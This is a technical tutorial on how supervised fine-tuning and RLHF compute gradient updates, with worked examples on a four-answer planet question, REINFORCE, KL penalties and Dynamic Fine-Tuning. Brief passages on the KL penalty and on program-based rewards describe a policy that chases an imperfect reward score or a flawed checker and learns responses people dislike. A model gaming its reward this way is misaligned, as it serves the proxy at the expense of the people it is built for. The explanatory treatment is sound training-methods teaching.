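# Gradient updates in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning from labels and learning from sampled rewards

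## The two training methods and the terms needed to compare them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to change a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. In SFT, somebody supplies a good response to each prompt, and training makes that response more probable. In RLHF, the model produces the responses, a second network scores them by predicting how much people would like them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers of chat assistants normally use both, with SFT first.

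Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both change a model using a gradient, which determines how to adjust each of the numbers inside the model. SFT computes the gradient from a known answer, while RLHF can only estimate it from a limited sample of answers and a score for each. RLHF is harder to run because the estimate is noisy, the score comes only once an answer is complete, and the score may be a poor measure of what people want. It is useful because it can improve a model on tasks where nobody can write the ideal answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

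### Tokens, logits and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. For Meta's LLaMa models, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give a vocabulary of 32,000. When the model has read some text, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

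pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training raises the first logit from 2 to 3, the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The other two tokens lose probability even though their logits do not change, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

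To write a response, the model samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution, and repeats until it samples a token that marks the end. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Practitioners nearly always use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum and avoids multiplying thousands of small numbers.

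A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The reinforcement learning term for this distribution is the policy, written π(y | x). The policy and the language model are the same object. Different draws from the policy can produce different responses to the same prompt.

Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes logits from text. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion of them. The trainer defines a loss, a single number that is lower when the model does better, and computes its gradient: for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. A gradient step then moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

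θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (In practice an optimiser such as AdamW rescales the step using a memory of earlier gradients.) Because the same parameters produce the distribution for every text, a step that makes one response more probable also shifts the probabilities of responses to other prompts, for better or worse. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, the refresher for a lecture course on these methods, points out that initial training and fine-tuning share this basic loop. What differs is mostly where the text comes from and which tokens count towards the loss.

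### Supervised fine-tuning

After its initial training, a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and responds with two more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. SFT addresses this by training the model on examples of answers.

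Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of prompts, each with a reference response from a person or a stronger model. For each pair, the trainer runs the model over the prompt and the reference response. At each position in the response, the model produces a probability distribution for the next token, given the prompt and the preceding reference tokens. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reference token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. In the usual form, which Sebastian Raschka writes out, the loss for the example is the average of these losses over the response tokens.

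The loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the aim is to train the model to answer prompts, not write them. Raschka points out that the model still processes the prompt and the gradient still flows back through that computation, so the model does learn how the prompt bears on the answer.

In supervised fine-tuning, every token has a complete target, which assigns probability 1 to the reference token and 0 to every other entry in the vocabulary. The model doesn't generate any text during training. It always predicts from the reference text, even where its own response would already have diverged from it, and the same examples can be reused on later passes through the data.

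### RLHF and the example of InstructGPT

The standard recipe for RLHF has three stages. Its best-known early application to a general assistant is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data. Their datasets are small by later standards, but they illustrate how much data each stage uses.

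The contractors first wrote responses, called demonstrations, to 12,725 training prompts, most of which they had also written. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations with ordinary SFT. The demonstrations averaged a little over 40 tokens across the training and validation data combined, so each supplied about 40 targets.

Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For 33,207 further training prompts, the contractors saw between four and nine responses from the models and ranked them. A ranking of four responses yields up to 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine up to 36, so the number of comparisons was far larger than the number of prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with the final layer that produces logits replaced by one that produces a single number. Its loss on a comparison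 is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the response that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about people. A gap of 0 predicts that they will prefer either response half the time, a gap of 1 predicts 73% for the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only gaps count, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

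The last stage is reinforcement learning itself, which used 31,144 training prompts with no human responses or labels attached. The model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A complete response sampled in this way is called a rollout, and its score is called its reward. The model produced 256,000 rollouts, about eight for each prompt, in batches of 512. PPO split each batch into eight parts and took one gradient step on each, for a total of 500 rounds of sampling and 4,000 gradient steps.

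Lambert's refresher gives two reasons why RLHF cannot simply differentiate the reward as SFT differentiates its loss. The reward is one number for a whole response and does not indicate the correct token at any position. It also depends on which tokens are sampled, and sampling is a discrete step that ordinary differentiation cannot handle. RLHF instead uses the policy gradient, which essentially raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled response by an amount that depends on its reward.

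That calculation is correct only if the samples are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model. Each gradient step changes the model's distribution slightly, so samples generated before the step are slightly out of date. InstructGPT's training met this condition only loosely, because by the time PPO reached the eighth part of a batch, it had updated the model seven times since the responses were generated. The *Definitions* appendix of Lambert's *RLHF Book* records a looser usage, in which "on-policy" also covers responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, such as the one that SFT produced. The sections below use the strict sense because it is the one that matters for the gradient.

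One more ingredient keeps the process in check. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint can end up with responses that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore lowered the reward of responses that had become much more probable than they were before the reinforcement learning. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The quantity that training maximises becomes

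r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the starting model of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, the logarithm is 4.6 and the response loses 0.09 from its reward. A response that has become less likely gains a little. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm equals the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical.

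In InstructGPT's case, reinforcement learning improved on training with demonstrations alone. Contractors rated the output of plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model, and the RLHF models highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. These ratings show what people liked on the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, and the judges came largely from the same group whose preferences had trained the reward model. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data showed similar preferences, which makes the result more convincing.

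Training recipes have since grown in size and number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Tülu 3, an open 2024 recipe that used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with a different kind of reward.

### Rewards from a program

That different kind is the verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check instead of a network's estimate of human preferences. The check might test whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. According to the RLHF Book, Lambert and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their work on Tülu 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. The method is not *RLHF* in the strict sense, because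 its reward uses no human feedback.

In the simplest case, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes as a formula, the reward is 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a prompt is then the pass rate, the probability that a response sampled from the model is correct, so raising one means raising the other. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass the check, the estimated pass rate is 0.25.

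Many experiments published in 2025 and 2026 use verifiable rewards, an approach that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls dominant for building reasoning models and agents. These experiments are still relevant to RLHF because the gradient estimator is the same: the policy gradient multiplies by a reward, whether a network or a test suite produced it. Results about sampling noise, or about dividing one score among hundreds of tokens, therefore apply to RLHF in principle. The size of the effects may differ, since a reward that is only 0 or 1 behaves differently from a continuous score.

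The behaviour of the reward does not carry over from RLHF to training with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, attributes the main uncertainty in RLHF to noisy and inconsistent human judgements. Verifiable rewards usually give a more reliable score, but correct responses may be so rare that the model hardly ever samples one. Use of the KL penalty also differs in practice. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models omit it.

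A program can also be a poor judge. Verma warns that nobody can flatter a checker, but it may check the wrong thing, and the model will then get better at the wrong thing. Even a correct check can be narrow. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares the methods on repairing faulty code written by people. SFT produced small, human-looking patches that did not reliably fix the fault, while verifiable rewards pushed towards working code, whether or not it resembled what a person would write. For many requests there is no check at all, and Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, still regard RLHF as a viable option for the more subjective tasks. The choice of reward affects how widely a result applies, so each experiment in the following sections comes with a note of which kind it used.

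The table below compares the SFT signal with the reward signal. Its second column applies to both reward models and verifiable rewards. The table omits the KL penalty, which can add a value at every token, because that penalty comes from comparing two models and does not evaluate the response.

| | SFT | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the response? | A person or another model, before training began | The model in training |
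| When does feedback arrive? | At every token | Once, after the last token |
| How many numbers does it contain? | One complete target per token, with a value for each entry in the vocabulary | One score per response |
| Is it random, given the prompt? | No, the reference response is fixed | Yes, another draw gives another response and perhaps another score |
| Do the data change as the model changes? | No | Yes, each update alters the distribution that the next responses come from |

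## Computing both updates for one prompt

Suppose a user asks a model to name the largest planet in the solar system, and the model can give only four answers, each one token long: Jupiter (the correct answer) with probability 0.1, Saturn with 0.6, Neptune with 0.2 and Mars with 0.1. Four responses are few enough to work out both updates by hand. They also allow an exact average of the reward-based update over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model.

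Each update begins as a gradient on the logits, which here is four numbers. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer to turn this gradient into changes to the model's parameters. This step is the same in both methods, so they can be compared by their logit gradients. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) compared the two gradients for text generation and found that they have almost the same form.

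### The supervised gradient

SFT raises the log-probability of the correct answer c. By the softmax formula, that log-probability is

log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of any answer k. The first term contributes 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just p_k. So

∂ log p_c / ∂z_k = 1[k = c] − p_k

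where 1[k = c] equals 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Written out for all four answers, that indicator is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), known as the one-hot label. The supervised gradient is the one-hot label minus the model's probabilities:

(1, 0, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1)

These numbers give the direction that raises the log-probability. The loss has a minus sign, so gradient descent on the loss follows this same direction.

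If the trainer could add this vector directly to the logits, Jupiter's probability would rise from 0.1 to about 0.30 and Saturn's would fall from 0.6 to about 0.40. Mars's probability would rise slightly, to 0.11, even though its logit would fall, because softmax depends only on differences between logits and Saturn's logit would fall much further.

The push on the correct logit is 1 − p_c, so it is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. It would be 0.99 if Jupiter had a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 if Jupiter had a probability of 0.9.

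The gradient is also exact for this prompt. Repeating the calculation with the same parameters gives the same four numbers, because the formula uses only the label and probabilities that the model has already computed. Randomness enters SFT only through the choice of training examples. Two different batches of 32 prompts give somewhat different average gradients, but each prompt's contribution contains no sampling error.

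### Deriving the policy gradient

Reward-based training has no label to subtract from. It has a reward r(y) for each response y, and it tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average over the responses that the model might write:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

Only the probabilities in this sum depend on the parameters θ, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y | x)

With four answers, the sum has only four terms and can be computed directly. A real model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to score. To estimate the gradient from a few samples, we need to write it as an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The sum above does not have that form because it weights the rewards by ∇π instead of π.

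A rule from calculus supplies the missing factor. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u, and therefore

∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

This is the log-derivative identity. Substituting it into the gradient gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

where E stands for the average over responses sampled from the policy. The vector ∇log π(y | x) is the score vector, the direction that makes response y more probable. To estimate the policy gradient, the trainer samples a response, obtains its reward and multiplies its score vector by that reward. Averaging over several samples makes the estimate more accurate.

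*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this method as REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for the update rule, which in current terms multiplies a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the score vector. Williams proved that if all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the true gradient of expected reward. Single estimates of the gradient may be far off, but they are unbiased, meaning that their errors average to zero.

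The derivation never differentiates the reward, because changing the parameters changes how often the model answers "Saturn" but not the reward for that answer. The reward can therefore come from a test suite, a person or any other procedure that returns a number. Ranzato and colleagues used the BLEU score, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. REINFORCE can use BLEU as the reward even though BLEU has no useful derivative.

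The KL penalty does depend on the parameters, because it contains log π(y | x). Differentiating it adds the term −β Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x), which by the log-derivative identity equals −β times the gradient of Σ_y π(y | x). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the extra term is zero on average. A trainer can therefore treat the penalised reward as a fixed number and still get an unbiased estimate of the gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation from its Spinning Up course, calls the fact that the average score vector is zero the "Expected Grad-Log-Prob" lemma. The same lemma shows that a trainer can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the expected gradient.

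### The expected gradient for the four answers

The score vector of a sampled answer y on the logits has the same form as the supervised gradient, with the sampled answer in place of the label: 1[k = y] − p_k. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target for this reason. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the four answers gives the expected gradient on logit k:

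Σ_y p_y r_y ( 1[k = y] − p_k ) = p_k r_k − p_k r̄ = p_k ( r_k − r̄ )

where r̄ is the mean reward, Σ_y p_y r_y. An answer's logit rises if its reward is above the model's current average and falls if it is below. The size of the push also depends on p_k, so an answer that the model rarely gives hardly moves, however good it is.

Take a verifiable reward of 1 for Jupiter and 0 for the rest. The mean reward is then the pass rate, 0.1, and the expected gradient is

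(0.09, −0.06, −0.02, −0.01)

This is exactly one tenth of the supervised gradient. When only one answer is correct, its probability p is also the pass rate. SFT maximizes log p, while reward-based training maximizes p, and by the log-derivative identity, ∇p = p ∇log p. Adding this smaller vector to the logits would raise Jupiter's probability only from 0.1 to about 0.113.

For a single prompt, a larger learning rate would make up the difference, and optimisers such as AdamW also rescale gradients that are uniformly small. But the factor p differs from prompt to prompt, and no single learning rate can correct for that. On the planet question, SFT pushes the correct logit by 0.9 and the expected reward gradient pushes it by 0.09. On an easier question, where the model already has a pass rate of 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 0.25. Most of the expected reward gradient's push therefore goes to the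 easier question.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument on this difference in weighting. They regard log p as the objective that trainers would choose if they could differentiate through sampling, and expected reward as a rough approximation to it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the factor 1/p in the gradient of log p gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare. Whether this extra weight is desirable depends on the developer's aim. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that plain REINFORCE maximises the average pass rate over a set of prompts, which suits a developer who wants that average to be as high as possible. In their analysis, sampling until a correct answer turns up and then fine-tuning on it comes close to maximising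 the logarithm instead.

### What a single rollout gives

In practice, the trainer estimates the expected gradient from sampled answers. The model answers "Jupiter" with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of 1. The estimate is then the score vector for Jupiter, which is the full supervised gradient (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1). Any other answer, with total probability 0.9, receives a reward of 0, so the estimate is (0, 0, 0, 0). These estimates average to the expected gradient, (0.09, −0.06, −0.02, −0.01), but on average nine rollouts in ten produce no update, and the tenth produces a step ten times as large as the average. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same pattern for training with 0/1 rewards in general.

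The noise-to-signal ratio measures how bad this is. Write g for the supervised gradient and ‖g‖² for its squared length, which here is 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.22. The estimate equals g with probability p and zero otherwise, so:

- its mean is p g, with squared length p²‖g‖²
- its average squared length is p‖g‖²
- its variance is the difference between the two, p‖g‖² − p²‖g‖² = p(1 − p)‖g‖²

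Dividing the variance by the squared length of the mean gives

p(1 − p)‖g‖² / p²‖g‖² = (1 − p) / p

For the planet question, the variance is 0.110 and the squared length of the mean is 0.0122, so the ratio is 9. At a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is 99. As success becomes rarer, both quantities shrink, but the squared length of the mean shrinks faster. The ratio therefore rises, and it determines how many samples the trainer needs.

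| Pass rate | Supervised push on the correct logit | Expected reward-based push | Noise-to-signal ratio, one rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Averaging over N independent rollouts divides the ratio by N. With 16 rollouts, the ratio falls to about 0.56 for the planet question. At a pass rate of 1%, it falls only to about 6.2, and there is an 85% chance that all 16 rollouts fail and the estimate is zero.

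The formula assumes a 0/1 reward, no baseline and only one correct response. If several different responses count as correct, as they nearly always do for longer text, (1 − p) / p becomes a lower bound. Different correct responses have different score vectors, and the squared length of their average is at most the average of their squared lengths, so the signal shrinks relative to the noise.

Classification tests this cleanly because the same task can supply a label or a reward. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where the image serves as the prompt and the class is a one-token answer. One version learned from the labels with cross-entropy, the usual name for the supervised loss. Another used REINFORCE with a standard baseline and received a reward of 1 for guessing the right class. Cross-entropy training improved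 steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with very many samples per image.

Sampling noise is only part of the reason. Tajwar and colleagues also tried an estimator that used the same kind of samples and rewards but divided the sum of the correct samples' score vectors by the number of correct samples, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. With enough samples per image, it closely followed cross-entropy training. *RL2ML* (2026) states the general principle that the average score vector of the successful samples estimates the gradient of log p. If 2 of 16 answers to the planet question are "Jupiter", REINFORCE gives 0.125 times the supervised gradient, while the average over successes gives the full supervised gradient. So weighting by pass rate caused much of the problem on ImageNet. Changing the divisor cannot help with a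 prompt that produced no successes.

Ranzato and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem with text and never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised model with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. Their reward was a graded overlap score, so (1 − p) / p does not apply exactly, but an untrained model gives any particular word a probability of around 0.0001, and a good sentence needs a series of suitable words. Modern training starts from a model that already writes fluently, but noise still matters. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one rollout per prompt with verifiable rewards, and performance dropped severely when they removed the prompt-specific baseline.

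### Graded rewards

So far the reward has contained less information than the label. That changes once it can distinguish between wrong answers. Suppose that a reward model gives Jupiter 1.0, Saturn 0.4 because it is at least the second-largest planet, Neptune 0.2 and Mars 0. The mean reward is

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.38

and the formula p_k ( r_k − r̄ ) gives an expected gradient of

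(0.062, 0.012, −0.036, −0.038)

The supervised gradient pushes Saturn down more than any other answer because the model gives it most often. The reward gradient raises Saturn slightly, since 0.4 is just above the current average, and lowers Mars the most. The label identifies the best answer and treats the other three as equally wrong, whereas the rewards rank all four. This difference hardly matters for a question with a single right answer, but for a request such as summarising an article, most of what a model could usefully learn is in the differences between imperfect responses. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT for summarisation as imitating good summaries without defining what makes a summary good.

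The gradient on Saturn is positive only at first. As Jupiter becomes more probable, the mean reward rises, and once it exceeds Saturn's reward, which stays at 0.4, the gradient on Saturn becomes negative.

The label still identifies the right answer, which the reward does not. A trainer who samples "Saturn" and sees a reward of 0.4 does not learn that "Jupiter" would have earned 1.0. The model has to produce "Jupiter" before that answer's reward can affect the update.

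Individual rollouts are also noisier than before, as the possible estimates show. Each vector lists Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars in that order.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Reward | Score vector | Estimate (reward × score vector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.1 | 1.0 | (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1) |
| Saturn | 0.6 | 0.4 | (−0.1, 0.4, −0.2, −0.1) | (−0.04, 0.16, −0.08, −0.04) |
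| Neptune | 0.2 | 0.2 | (−0.1, −0.6, 0.8, −0.1) | (−0.02, −0.12, 0.16, −0.02) |
| Mars | 0.1 | 0 | (−0.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Sampling "Neptune" raises Neptune's logit by 0.16, even though the expected gradient lowers it. Sampling any answer with a positive reward raises that answer's logit. The logit of a below-average answer falls on average only because sampling the other answers lowers it by more. The noise-to-signal ratio is about 21, compared with 9 for the 0/1 reward.

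Adding a constant to every reward makes this much worse. The expected gradient stays the same, because it depends only on r_k − r̄, but the constant multiplies every sampled score vector. Adding 100 to all four rewards would raise the ratio to about 870,000. This matters in practice in RLHF because reward models have no natural zero point. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline.

An unbiased estimate does not guarantee that training ends at the best answer, either. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that if the trainer could follow the exact gradient on the logits, the expected reward would approach its maximum, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Sampled updates are less dependable. Williams discusses a simple learner with two possible actions that always moves, on average, towards the better one but still has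 some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. In the planet example, a long run of "Saturn" samples could make Saturn so probable that the model almost never samples "Jupiter" again.

### Responses of many tokens

A response of T tokens has log-probability

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so both formulas extend position by position. If pₜ is the vector of probabilities at position t, the gradients on the logits at that position are

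- SFT: onehot(y*ₜ) − pₜ, where y* is the reference response
- REINFORCE: r(y) × ( onehot(yₜ) − pₜ ), where y is the sampled response

Reinforcement learning also allows for an environment that responds unpredictably to each action. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that text generation has no such uncertainty, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token. The only probabilities in the formula are therefore the model's token probabilities.

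Suppose the model writes "Saturn is largest", giving the three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and receives a reward of 0.4. The logits of the sampled tokens rise by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The harmless word "is" gets credit along with the wrong planet because the same reward multiplies every token's gradient. Williams proved that the gradient estimate remains unbiased in this case, but reported that learning from one reward at the end of a sequence was especially slow.

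Length also affects the pass rate. If only one 100-token response counted as correct and the model gave each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, the pass rate would be about 0.00003 and the noise-to-signal ratio about 38,000. SFT on the same response would get an exact gradient at all 100 positions. Real tasks accept many responses, so the pass rate is usually far higher.

In code, an SFT update for one prompt looks like this:

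```
logits = model(prompt + reference)         # one pass covers every position
logp   = log_prob(logits, reference)       # one value per reference token
loss   = -mean(logp)
loss.backward()                            # compute the gradient
optimizer.step()                           # change the parameters
```

A plain REINFORCE update with one rollout needs two more lines:

```
response = sample(model, prompt)           # one token at a time, no gradient
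r        = reward(prompt, response)        # an ordinary number, held constant
logits   = model(prompt + response)
logp     = log_prob(logits, response)      # one value per sampled token
loss     = -r * sum(logp)
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

`log_prob` selects the log-probabilities of only the response tokens. With several rollouts, the trainer averages their losses before calling `backward`. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the core of the update in nearly the same form, but with the advantage in place of the raw reward.

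The SFT listing takes a mean over tokens, while the REINFORCE listing takes a sum, as in the derivation. Dividing the sum for each sampled response by the response's length would give a long response less weight than a short one with the same reward, which would bias the estimate of the gradient of expected reward.

The added lines account for much of the extra computing time. SFT processes the whole reference response in one pass, but sampling generates the tokens one after another. The two listings are otherwise so similar that *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) expresses both updates as cases of a single formula.

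### Reading the loss during training

Both programs print a number called "loss", but the two can't be read the same way. In SFT, the loss on held-out examples measures how well the model predicts reference responses, so a falling value is a sign of progress. The REINFORCE loss is a surrogate. Its gradient is correct at the current parameters when the samples come from the current model, but its value doesn't track performance.

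The value of the surrogate loss can be misleading. With a 0/1 reward and one correct answer, which the model samples with probability p, the surrogate loss averages −p log p over many rollouts, while the cross-entropy loss on that answer is −log p.

| Pass rate | Cross-entropy loss | Average surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
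| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The surrogate loss rises when a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 37%. If the pass rate drops from 10% to 1% instead, the loss falls, because the model rarely produces a correct answer and wrong answers contribute zero.

According to OpenAI, the surrogate can't be read as a supervised loss because its data come from the model itself, and so shift with every update, and because it isn't an estimate of expected reward. Reducing it on one fixed batch can do harm. Once a baseline makes some weights negative, the trainer can drive the loss towards minus infinity just by making the below-average responses less and less probable, whatever the model writes instead. OpenAI advises ignoring the loss and watching the average reward.

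That average also has sampling error. For a 0/1 reward, the standard error of a pass rate p estimated from N independent rollouts is √( p(1 − p) / N ), or about 1.3 percentage points for 512 rollouts at a pass rate of 10%. A change from 10% to 11% between two such batches could easily be sampling error, so a trainer needs more batches or a larger fixed evaluation set before concluding that the model has improved.

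## Rewriting one update as the other

On the planet question, the supervised gradient and the expected reward gradient pointed in the same direction and differed only in length. Several papers build on this overlap, some to make SFT behave more like reinforcement learning and some to do the reverse. They start from the fact that both updates are weighted averages of score vectors:

E[ w(y) ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from a distribution q

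A training method specifies the distribution q that supplies the responses and the weight w(y) of each response. In SFT, q is the dataset and every weight is 1. In REINFORCE, q is the current model and the weight is the reward, or the advantage if there is a baseline.

### SFT as a policy gradient

A trainer who wants an average over one distribution but has samples from another can correct for the mismatch with importance weights. Each sample is multiplied by its probability under the wanted distribution, divided by its probability under the one that produced it. SFT's dataset puts all its probability on the reference response y*. If the samples come from the model instead, the importance weight is 1/π(y* | x) for the reference response and 0 for anything else:

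∇log π(y* | x) = E[ ( 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) ) ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

Only one term of this average is nonzero, and in that term the probability of sampling y* cancels the weight. For the planet question, one rollout in ten is "Jupiter", and its weight of 10 makes the estimate (9, −6, −2, −1). The other nine give zero, so the average is (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1), which is the supervised gradient.

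Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, interpret the SFT gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 if the model reproduces the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, multiplied by 1/π, where π is the probability the model assigns to the reference. This factor grows without limit as the reference becomes less likely, and they attribute unstable training and SFT's weaker performance on new problems to it.

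The instability argument is weaker than it looks. A weight of 10 would cause very large updates if the trainer sampled from the model, but SFT never does. Its gradient on the correct logit has size 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1. SFT still gives unlikely responses more weight than maximizing expected reward does, as described in the previous section.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the probability of that token:

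loss = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for the reference token at position t, and sg ("stop-gradient") means the trainer treats the multiplier as a constant. For a one-token answer, the update direction is p ∇log p, which equals ∇p. DFT therefore computes the expected reward gradient of the planet question, (0.09, −0.06, −0.02, −0.01), exactly and without sampling.

In the derivation, the loss is weighted by the probability of the whole response, which for longer responses is usually so small that the loss nearly vanishes. Wu and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks went from 15.92 to 15.75. Weighting each token's loss by that token's probability instead raised the average to 31.58. The token-level version departs from the derivation, so its success is only weak evidence about whether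 the diagnosis was right.

The gains are large. Each model below trained on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the scores are average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
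| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

The result was reversed on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, where SFT improved accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%. DFT hardly trains on the tokens that state a fact the model hasn't learned, because the model assigns those tokens a low probability.

### Criticism of the probability weight

Suppose the training data continue a certain text with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time. SFT maximises 0.6 log p(so) + 0.4 log p(thus), which is highest when the model reproduces the 60/40 split. DFT follows the gradient of 0.6 p(so) + 0.4 p(thus), which is highest when the model always writes "so". *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in general, DFT eventually moves all probability to the most common token in the data. *PriFT* (2026) found that during training, many initially likely tokens rose quickly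 towards probability 1, while many unlikely ones stayed near 0.

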